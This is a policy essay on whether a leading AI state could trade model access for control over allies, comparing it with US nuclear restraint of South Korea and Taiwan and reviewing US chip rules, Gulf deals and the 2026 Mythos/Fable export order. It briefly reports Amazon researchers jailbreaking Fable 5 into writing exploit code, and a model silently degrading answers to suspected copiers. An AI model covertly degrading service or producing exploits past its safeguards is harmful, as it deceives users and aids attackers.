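*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a formal model, built with AI in mind, to explain why sharing technology can persuade a laggard to drop out of a technology race when cash would not. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and carry on. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once the laggard has fallen too far behind to catch up, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, so the leader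 has a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries can build nuclear weapons but only 9 have. They think help with civilian nuclear technology was an important reason for restraint in countries such as Egypt and Ukraine.

But a country that has fallen behind and can still catch up is also closer to a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help are more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they face threats. Such help trains scientists and makes a bomb less expensive to build. India's 1974 test is the best-known example, since its reactor came from Canada and its heavy water allegedly from the United States.

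A supplier's leverage depends on what it shares. A country that buys a power reactor from abroad needs fuel and parts for decades, which the supplier can withhold. A country that can enrich its own uranium is less dependent, and a reprocessing plant also gives it plutonium. This is why American officials in the 1970s accepted power reactors in South Korea and Taiwan but fought hard to keep reprocessing plants out.

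### South Korea reopens the bargain

South Korea now exports power reactors, but its 2015 agreement with the United States still requires it to get American consent before enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel supplied by the United States. Japan has long had permission to reprocess, and many South Koreans resent the difference. In early 2023, *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (The Diplomat) reported a survey in which nearly 77 per cent of respondents thought South Korea needed its own nuclear weapons programme. That April the United States gave South Korea a joint group for consulting on nuclear strategy, much as it had given West Germany a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT.

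In October 2025 President Trump approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. The two governments confirmed this in a joint fact sheet in November and promised to work together on finding fuel for the submarines. The submarines needed a separate legal arrangement, because the 2015 agreement rules out military uses. In the fact sheet, the United States also supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, and South Korea promised to raise defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP and buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030.

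The United States was now offering to loosen its control over a client's technology in return for money and a larger military contribution. Even if South Korea kept every promise, an enrichment plant would shorten the time it needed to build a bomb. Dalton (2026) describes officials and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw who again see possible merits in allies having nuclear weapons. If American policy came to accept allied nuclear weapons, clients would no longer have to choose between protection and a bomb.

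### Visible facilities, scarce material and long lead times

For half a century Washington could enforce the bargain partly because nuclear programmes are hard to hide. A reactor is a large building, and nobody can secretly copy or move it as they could a trained AI model. Inspectors can count its fuel rods and track them, which is why an unmonitored exit from a fuel pond in Taiwan caused such alarm.

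The material for a bomb is also scarce. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, and a country can get that much only by running a reactor and reprocessing its fuel. In the 1970s very few countries could sell a reprocessing plant, so Washington could block South Korea's main route to a bomb by persuading a handful of friendly governments not to sell it one.

Building a bomb also took years. In November 1972 American intelligence analysts judged that Taiwan was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978. South Korea's Project 890 had run for about two years when the American embassy reported it, but it was still far from producing a bomb, so the late discovery did little harm.

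These advantages were weakest against small laboratory experiments. South Korea's experiments went unnoticed for years. But in Taiwan, where the Americans had an informant inside the institute, American officials reached the hot cell in 1988 before the Taiwanese had separated any plutonium in it.

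## What an AI leader could offer and what control it could ask for

Washington stopped the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes partly by threatening to withhold things both countries needed, such as loans and reactor fuel. A state that leads in AI could also offer its clients AI access, or withhold it. AI access means permission to use frontier models (the most capable at a given time), or the chips and data centres that run them, on terms set by the supplier or its government. In return for access, the leading state could ask for a say over what its clients develop themselves.

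### Who has proposed what

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary that quotes the passage, interprets the offer as a way to get autocracies to stop competing with democracies.

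In June 2026 Amodei published a fuller plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The coalition's members would share chips and chip-making machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules and defend one another with AI-driven cyberdefences, drones and intelligence. Amodei writes of "each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs", but this is hard to reconcile with his requirement that members restrict their exports and adopt safeguards against AI-powered repression at home. The ban on supplying adversaries resembles the clause on third powers in Japan's 1951 treaty. Whether the coalition would be a hierarchy depends mostly on who decides if a member has met its standards, and Amodei leaves that open.

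Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) gives a longer list of what the United States could offer, and comes closest to describing a full exchange of access for control. Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger. Monitored use of a model counts as benefit-sharing, while power-sharing includes giving another state a copy of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does) or a veto over how the leader uses its most advanced systems. If the United States wants another state to give up its own advanced AI programme, Justen thinks benefits may not be enough. The two categories overlap, though, because a very large payment that nobody can take back also makes the recipient stronger.

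*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere, describes three motives for sharing AI's benefits. These are to help poorer countries grow faster, to let those countries shape their own technology, and to advance the interests of the leading states, for instance by giving access only to countries that accept safety rules or help keep chips from rivals. These aims can conflict. A supplier that forbids its clients to develop competing models, or makes them use only its data centres, gains influence by preventing the independence that many recipients want.

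Two proposals about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, offer less to states that hold back. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. States that join might receive security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. Only members could own or run chips that, if unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence, so much of the reward for joining is exemption from a ban that the coalition would impose. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival powers to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Their conclusion mentions "negotiated benefit-sharing" as part of a slow, internationally supervised project, but does not give its terms.

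### What the protector could offer

| Offer | What the client would gain | How the protector could keep a hold on it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored use of frontier models | Better research, software and public services | Filters, usage records, lower speeds, older models |
| Chips | The ability to run models on its own soil, and perhaps to train some | Export licences, limits built into the hardware |
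| AI-based defence | Protection from cyberattacks, drones, missiles or engineered diseases | Control of the models and their updates |
| Money | Grants, infrastructure or a share of AI profits | Payment in instalments |
| Conventional guarantees | Troops, a defence treaty or nuclear protection | The decision whether to fight |

Monitored use gives the protector the most precise control. The client sends requests to the protector's computers and receives answers, but never holds the model's weights. Justen notes that the protector could offer a model one to three generations old, or a narrow model for medicine instead of a general one. It could also filter the answers, watch the client's use in real time or audit it occasionally, and limit the speed or the number of copies that run at once. A protector could therefore respond to a dispute by making the client's service slightly worse, whereas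 military protection by an infantry division is much harder to reduce in small steps.

Chips are riskier to hand over because a client can often use the same ones to run an existing AI model or to train a new one. With nuclear technology, Washington could let South Korea have reactors while refusing it a reprocessing plant. A protector that supplies chips would have to inspect what the client does with the chips or rely on hardware that blocks large training runs. Dennis and colleagues think such hardware still needs a lot of research.

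Defensive AI is easier to give because the protector often benefits too. A cyberattack on one country may spread to others. Dennis and colleagues compare this with the tracking data on orbiting objects that the United States shares, even with China, to prevent collisions. Money is the most flexible offer, but governments often pay less than they promise. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in foreign aid. Justen also lists conventional protection, including nuclear protection in extreme cases. A client that fears invasion would probably insist on some of it, because access to a model does not replace an army.

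### What it could ask for

| Demand | What the client would give up | How the protector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Models above an agreed size | Chip records and power use, so long as large models need thousands of chips |
| Secure data centres | Free choice of staff and equipment | Audits |
| Inspection | Some commercial and military secrecy | Its inspectors would know if the client kept them out |
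| Aligned export controls | Trade with the protector's rivals | Customs records, which miss smuggling |
| No rival suppliers | The chance to play suppliers off against each other | Easily for data centres, less so for models that people download |
| No national frontier programme | The chance to do without the protector | Chip records, hiring and inspection |

These demands differ most in how much they weaken the client's outside option. Securing a data centre against theft hardly weakens the client, which may want to do it anyway. A ban on rival suppliers leaves the client with no other supplier, like a country with no outside allies in Lake's index. If it also ends its own programme, it can no longer supply itself.

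Most states have no frontier programme to end. In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues counted the United States and China as the main frontier states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them. Other clients could only promise not to start a programme. They would give up little now by doing so, and the promise is probably worth little to the protector. The protector has more to gain from countries that supply something it needs. The United States had to coordinate its chip controls with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea because they are part of the supply chain. Justen suggests offering Taiwan more protection and money in return for secure supplies and tighter controls on competitors. Taiwan could ask for much more than a country that only wants to use the models.

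### AI access compared with troops and nuclear guarantees

AI access already looks a little like alliance policy. According to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), Washington decides which NATO members may use the most cyber-capable American models. But AI access differs from older kinds of protection in several ways that affect both the protector's leverage and the client's trust.

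| | Troops | Nuclear guarantee | AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to withdraw it | Months or years | None, though the client may not find out until a war | Minutes |
| What the client can store | Weapons and training | Nothing | Only work it has already done |
| Who supplies it | A government | A government | Mostly companies, under a government's rules |
| Burden of adding a client | Heavy | Light in peacetime, possibly enormous in war | Light, if there are chips to spare |
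| Value over time | Lasts as long as the threat | Lasts as long as the threat | Falls as cheaper models catch up |

An AI supplier can cut off a client almost at once, whereas Carter never managed to withdraw US ground troops from South Korea. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. A protector that can act this fast has more leverage, because the client has no time to lobby against the decision or find a substitute. The client also has more to fear, since it could lose its cyberdefences on the day of an attack.

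AI access is more reassuring than a defence treaty in one respect, because a client can check every day whether it still has access to the model, but cannot be certain that its protector will fight until a war comes. It is harder for the client to check whether the answers it gets are as good as those other users get. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised because its new model had silently limited its responses to users suspected of trying to copy its technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*.

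A client cannot stockpile access to an AI model the way it can stockpile reactor fuel or ammunition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client loses 2 units for every month without supply and needs 12 months to find a new supplier. With an eight-month reserve, it would go four months without supply after a cut-off and lose 4 × 2 = 8. With no reserve, it would lose 12 × 2 = 24, which makes the protector's threat three times as strong. The client does keep what it has already made with the model, such as a new drug or repaired software, so depending on a foreign model is safer for research than for running a hospital or watching a network for intruders.

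Because companies supply the models, a client has to trust both a government and a firm. In *AI Emerges as New Factor in Western Alliance Strategy* (2026), Emanuele Rossi observes that states "depend on technological capabilities they often neither develop nor own". A government can easily force a company to cut off a client. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. It is harder to force a company to serve a client well for decades at a price the client can pay, so the protector's threats to cut off access are easier to believe than its promises to maintain it. Clients have some reassurance because companies want to keep foreign customers and therefore have a reason to lobby against cut-offs.

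Giving another client state access to an AI model requires little except computing time, so a protector can offer access widely and accept small concessions in return. For the same reason, a client can infer little from access about whether the protector would fight for it. A contract to use a model does not commit the protector the way a brigade on the border does, because an attacker can invade the client without killing any of the protector's soldiers. Large American data centres in the client's territory might commit the United States a little, but probably less than a brigade would.

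Access also loses value as other models improve, because the client gains only the frontier model's advantage over the best one it could get elsewhere. If the frontier model is worth 10 a year to the client and a free one is worth 7, the client should make concessions worth at most 3 a year for access. China's leading developers are months behind the American ones, and in July 2026 *AI Emerges as New Factor in Western Alliance Strategy* put DeepSeek eight months behind. That lag hardly matters to a tax office, but it could matter a great deal to an agency whose attackers have the newest models. The protector's leverage should therefore be greatest in cyber and military uses.

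To maintain that leverage, the protector has to keep improving its own models or slow the spread of others. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for concessions from its clients.

### The negotiation after the client gives up its programme

AI access is a poor reward for a permanent concession, because the protector can reopen the terms once the client has conceded. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that access is worth 10 a year to a client and its own programme is worth 5. The client would make concessions worth up to 5 for a one-year deal. But once the client ends its programme, its researchers find jobs abroad and its chips age. A year later, its best alternative is free models worth 1, so the protector can demand concessions worth up to 9.

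A client that foresees this will compare n years of its own programme, worth 5n, with one good year followed by n − 1 poor ones. The most it will concede in the first year is

10 + (n − 1) − 5n = 9 − 4n.

| Years ahead that the client considers | Value of keeping its programme | Value of signing, before the first year's concession | Most it will concede in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
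| 2 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | 20 | 13 | −7 |
| 10 | 50 | 19 | −31 |

A negative figure means the protector would have to compensate the client for signing, in addition to giving it free access. The protector could cover the 31, since it would collect 9 × 9 = 81 over the next nine years. But it would have to hand over the compensation at the start, in a form it could not take back, such as money or a copy of the weights. That is why Justen thinks a state may want power as well as benefits before it stops developing AI.

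If the protector could bind itself to demand only 4 a year, the client would get 6 a year instead of 5, so it would gladly sign. The protector would also gain if supplying access cost it less than 4 a year. They may fail to agree only because the client cannot rely on the protector to keep its demand at 4.

Taiwan faced a milder form of this problem when it lost its defence treaty soon after giving up its plutonium, but it still had the engineers to start again. Justen suggests a similar safeguard for AI, in which a country pauses its programme without dismantling it, so that it can restart if the other side breaks the agreement. This would help for a while, but an AI programme paused for two years restarts two years behind, whereas a mothballed reprocessing plant would still yield the same plutonium.

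Before negotiating, a client can also make its programme look more valuable. Justen warns that states might speed up their AI development to get a better reward for slowing it down. If the client in the example raised the value of its programme from 5 to 7, even a protector that kept its promises could demand no more than 3 a year. Until the parties signed, the offer could therefore increase the development it was meant to prevent.

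The leader's promises would be least credible if AI made it so strong that it no longer needed its clients. A protector keeps its promises partly because it wants bases, votes and chip-making machines from its clients. Justen argues that a country with extremely advanced AI might be able to break nearly all its commitments with few consequences, and that other states might refuse a deal merely because they expected this. That would make them harder to persuade just when the leader most wanted their agreement.

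### What could bind the protector

Justen mentions a deposit that the protector would lose if it broke its word. In the ten-year example, raising its demand from 4 to 9 after the first year would earn the protector an extra 5 a year for nine years, or 45 in total. A deposit of 20 would be too small to deter it, but one of 50 might be enough if whoever held the money were willing to defy the most powerful state in the world.

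Shared ownership would give the client some insurance. If its government bought shares in the leading AI companies through a fund, it could keep receiving dividends after losing access to their models. But a fund with 5 per cent of the votes cannot decide whom a company serves, and no group of shareholders can overrule a lawful order to cut off foreigners. The protector's government could also force the fund to sell its shares.

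The client could seize data centres on its soil after a quarrel with the protector. It could then use the chips to run open-weight models, which anyone can download, until newer hardware made the chips obsolete. To run the protector's frontier models, it would also need usable copies of the weights. The protector has good reason to withhold these, because the client could copy them or let someone steal them. The protector may also insist on chips that it can disable from abroad, which would leave the client with little worth seizing.

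Hendrycks and colleagues point out a related problem within countries, where a government that shares AI's wealth with its citizens could later withhold it. They suggest giving each citizen a key to a portion of computing power that only that person could activate or lease out. States could hold similar keys, but whoever ran the data centre could still turn off the electricity. The keys would be much safer if the data centre stood in the client's own territory and the protector had no way to disable the chips.

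A client might instead ask for rights over decisions, such as which models the leader develops and how it uses them. Many of these rights would be as weak as West Germany's seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, only the United States and China would hold vetoes at first, and they could invite other members to join their debates. Even a client with a real veto could only block the release of a dangerous model, not make the protector supply a useful one. A protector willing to break a treaty might also ignore the veto.

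Each remedy depends on the client keeping something that the protector wants and cannot easily take. This favours countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, which help make chips. A client whose main concession is to close its own laboratory has much less to withhold afterwards.

### Whether the exchange would make AI safer

The best argument for the exchange is that fewer countries would race to build dangerous AI. Developers who fear losing may skip safety tests, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that a share in the winner's benefits would make losing less bad. With fewer frontier programmes, thieves would have fewer places to steal a dangerous model from, and fewer governments could release one that nobody can recall. Justen adds that a leader with a secure lead could slow down and do more safety work.

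How much this would help depends on who drops out and how the others respond. If each frontier developer independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, with ten developers and about 6 per cent with three. But if the remaining three face less competition and scrutiny, grow careless and have a 7 per cent chance each, the total is about 20 per cent, slightly higher than with ten.

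The countries most likely to accept the exchange are American allies whose developers are well behind the leaders, so their dropping out would do little to slow a race between American and Chinese companies. Dennis and colleagues also cite models in which sharing technology makes a race worse, because a laggard that has almost caught up has more reason to try to win. These models are compatible with Stafford and Trager's argument that sharing can persuade a laggard to drop out, but they mean that the result depends on what the leader shares and how closely it can watch the recipient.

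These gains are uncertain, and the exchange would concentrate power and create a single point of failure. If thirty governments ran their cyberdefences on the same two models, one flaw could expose all of them, and the protector could threaten any of them with losing access. This would be domination in Lanoszka's sense even if the protector never made a threat. Dennis and colleagues describe how threats might come later. The supplier offers favourable terms at first, the clients build their public services on foreign models, and the supplier then threatens to cut them off unless they change their policies.

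In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the democratic coalition strategy is against American interests as well, and reports that some people privately call it "hegemony". In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects to Amodei's plan on more practical grounds. Inspectors have to go where the risks are, which will often be outside the coalition, and countries that had no part in writing the rules have less reason to cooperate. Ryan also notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits. The NPT and the IAEA, by contrast, were meant to include rivals as well as allies.

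Ryan is right about inspection, but wider membership does not by itself remove the hierarchy. Dennis and colleagues point out that the NPT also created a lasting inequality between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, and that the states without them have come to resent it.

Safety justifies some demands much better than others. Requiring secure data centres and joint work on cyberdefence reduces real dangers and leaves the client able to leave the alliance. Making a distant competitor close its programme probably does less for safety and makes that country far more dependent. A client that closed its programme in exchange for access alone would be making a bad bargain, even if it trusted the protector's present government.

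## How the United States has used access to AI since 2025

The United States did not offer any country that bargain between January 2025 and July 2026. It rationed chips, sold them, and for a few weeks cut off all foreign users from two American models, but none of its main measures involved asking an ally to close its own AI programme.

| Measure | What other countries got | What Washington wanted in return | Whom it bound | Military protection |
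|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rule, January 2025 | Chips, in amounts that depended on the country | Secure data centres and, for a larger quota, aligned export controls | Almost nobody, because the government dropped it two days before companies had to comply | None |
| Agreement with the United Arab Emirates, May 2025 | Chips for a very large data centre | Investment and safeguards against smuggling | Mainly companies, through export licences | A separate letter of intent on defence |
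| Agreements with Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Chips and AI systems | Investment and safeguards against smuggling | Mainly companies, through export licences | A separate defence agreement |
| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | A part in joint work on supply chains | Cooperation on supply chains | Nobody, because it is a political declaration | None |
| Wider access to Mythos, June 2026 | A model that finds software flaws | Security requirements for each user, set by Anthropic | The users | None |
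| Controls on Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | Nothing | Nothing from allies, but better safeguards from Anthropic | Anthropic | None |

### The tiered chip rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a rule on exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) compares the rule's three tiers to first class, coach and no ticket. Eighteen countries could buy as many chips as they liked. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Every other country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time, until the end of 2027.

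A government in the middle tier could double its quota by signing an arrangement with Washington. In return, it would have to align its export controls, technology security and clean-energy efforts with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This came closer than any of the other measures to trading AI access for control over a client's policy. Individual companies could get up to 320,000 chips if they met strict security standards. Harithas adds that companies from the middle tier would face close scrutiny of their efforts to stop depending on Chinese suppliers.

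The rule would have held back AI development in the middle tier too. Harithas says it aimed to keep those countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it defined as models trained with 10²⁶ operations, about ten times as many as GPT-4. The quotas limited total processing power, so they covered fewer chips as chips improved. By his calculation, a quota of 50,000 H100s would cover about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300s. If performance kept doubling every 1.9 years, it would cover about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. A country that used its whole quota would have the same computing power, but much less relative to the leading companies.

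The tier system was more a form of rationing than a bargain, because no concession would have moved a country into the top tier. Harithas thought that even countries with no realistic chance of reaching the frontier would resent the system, since being forbidden to try is harder to accept than having no chance of success.

The tiers also matched American military protection poorly. Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Greece and Portugal are all NATO members, but the rule put them in the middle tier, along with Israel. The top tier included Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, which has had no American defence treaty since 1980. Harithas infers that Washington was also judging how well each country could stop chips from reaching China. A client could therefore be subject to a quota even if it hosted American troops and supported American policy.

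The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department criticized the rule for burdening American companies and harming relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It promised a replacement. A later draft rule would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, but the department withdrew it in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported.

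In the meantime, the administration turned to promoting exports. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and software abroad. The stated purposes of the White House order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, are to strengthen relationships with allies and to "secure our continued technological dominance". IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* describes the programme as in some ways an alternative to the tiered rule. Buyers would not have to make policy concessions to Washington, though they could still come to depend on American suppliers.

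### The Gulf agreements

Two days after dropping the tiered rule, Trump announced an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates during a visit to Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, using American chips. In return, the Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and to bring their national security regulations closer to American ones, with protections against the diversion of American technology. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. During the same visit, the two governments separately signed a letter of intent on a defence partnership.

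The agreements with Saudi Arabia, announced in November 2025, were broader. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Saudi Ties Deepen* lists F-35 fighters, nearly three hundred tanks, cooperation on AI, and an increase in promised Saudi investment from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. Middle East AI News' *US–Saudi Strategic AI Partnership signed* links the chip exports to a White House policy of easing export controls in return for investment.

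Of recent deals, the one between the United States and Saudi Arabia seems most likely to have joined AI access to military protection, since the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced the two agreements together as part of one strategic partnership. But the agreements are separate documents. Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman signed the defence agreement, according to the Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia and US sign strategic defense agreement* (2025), while the two foreign ministers signed the AI partnership. The ministers' joint statement, quoted in Argaam's *Saudi Arabia, US sign strategic AI partnership* (2025), mentions a wish to "deepen shared security commitments", which is too general to make either agreement depend on the other. The two were probably linked in the negotiations, where each side could weigh the whole package, but that link is weaker than a rule under which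 Saudi Arabia would lose its chips if it broke a promise about defence.

Washington also did not ask the Gulf states to hold back their own AI. That November, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Each approval was more than two and a half times the entire national quota under the tiered rule, though a company that met the rule's security standards could have had about 84,000 by the end of 2027. Both countries have their own language models, the Emirates' Falcon and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, and can use imported chips to improve them. In Morrow's terms, the Gulf states gave up some autonomy over their security rules and choice of suppliers, but they bought most of their access.

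### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States and several partners, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, signed the Pax Silica Declaration on securing the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. The declaration is not a treaty and does not promise defence. It differs from the Gulf agreements because the United States needs products that some members make, such as memory chips from South Korea and chip-making equipment from Japan.

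The European Union and several European governments joined in late June 2026, while the White House was still restricting their access to the most capable American models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. If Washington had been trading access for cooperation, this would have been an obvious time to offer access. Days later, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU wanted further talks about access, but that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

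### Wider access to Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human specialists, so the company did not release it to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview version to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that White House officials had already opposed, on security grounds, a plan to give some 70 more companies access to the model. Foreign governments also wanted access, but Stanciuc reports that at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate the model.

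On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* names Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the other countries. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also about to join, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company chose organisations whose software many people depend on, and it did not ask their governments to change any policy.

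### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order applied to every country and to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

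The legal basis was export control law, which had previously affected AI mainly through chips. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote that they understood the order to be an "is informed" letter. The department can use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence, without first making a general rule. The members cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns technology that foreign military intelligence services might use, and asked what evidence supported such a risk and whether rival models had the same abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

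Whether the law reaches that far is less clear. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that export controls have not traditionally covered remote use, in which the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote use. Rozenshtein thought the order had a plausible legal basis, but that a ban on all foreign access would need evidence that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

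The two sides disagreed about this. Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had jailbroken the model, bypassing its safeguards. The government had asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

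The other company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models. All eight succeeded, including an older, much smaller Anthropic model and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the finding is specific and others could repeat the test. If it is right, the order kept allies from using a capability they could get from China.

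### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), every organisation on the list was American. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

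Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. The known changes all came from Anthropic, which trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

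No foreign government had to promise anything, and no promise could have shortened the cut-off. Kessler said the lesson was for American companies, which now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Allied reactions

European politicians reacted angrily. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, both on the nationalist right, joined the calls for European control over AI. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, disagreed, arguing that Europe was better off without models that had such weak safeguards.

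The practical harm was probably small, because comparable models from OpenAI were still available and European governments had not yet built much on Anthropic's. Chatham House counts the EU's access to Mythos among the losses, but on 1 July Regnier said talks to gain access were still under way, so ENISA may not have started using the model. Cyber defenders had more reason to complain, because they were competing with attackers to find the same flaws. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, more than 100 senior American and allied experts signed an open letter within a week asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

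Allied governments also had no established forum for raising the matter. At the G7 summit in France, days after the order, leaders met the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chatham House mentions attempts there to negotiate a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* found that the meeting was inconclusive and did not address the order. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in setting such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

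NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. Shortly before the summit, Stanciuc expected that the official programme would barely mention access to AI, even though European members were demanding access and building their own defence AI. Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber affairs, argued that NATO had to adapt because AI was changing the threats it faced. NATO's treaty gives members no claim on a private company's model, so an ally that wanted Mythos had to approach Anthropic, the Commerce Department or both.

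### A domestic dispute with effects abroad

The order looks more like the result of a domestic security dispute than of alliance policy. The administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release for everyone, and AI Frontiers considers it plausible that officials wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too and used export controls because those were available. The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign researchers from the model they were helping to build, which a policy aimed at allies would probably not have done.

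Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic was fighting the decision in court. Rozenshtein notes that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. But hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, because later in June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

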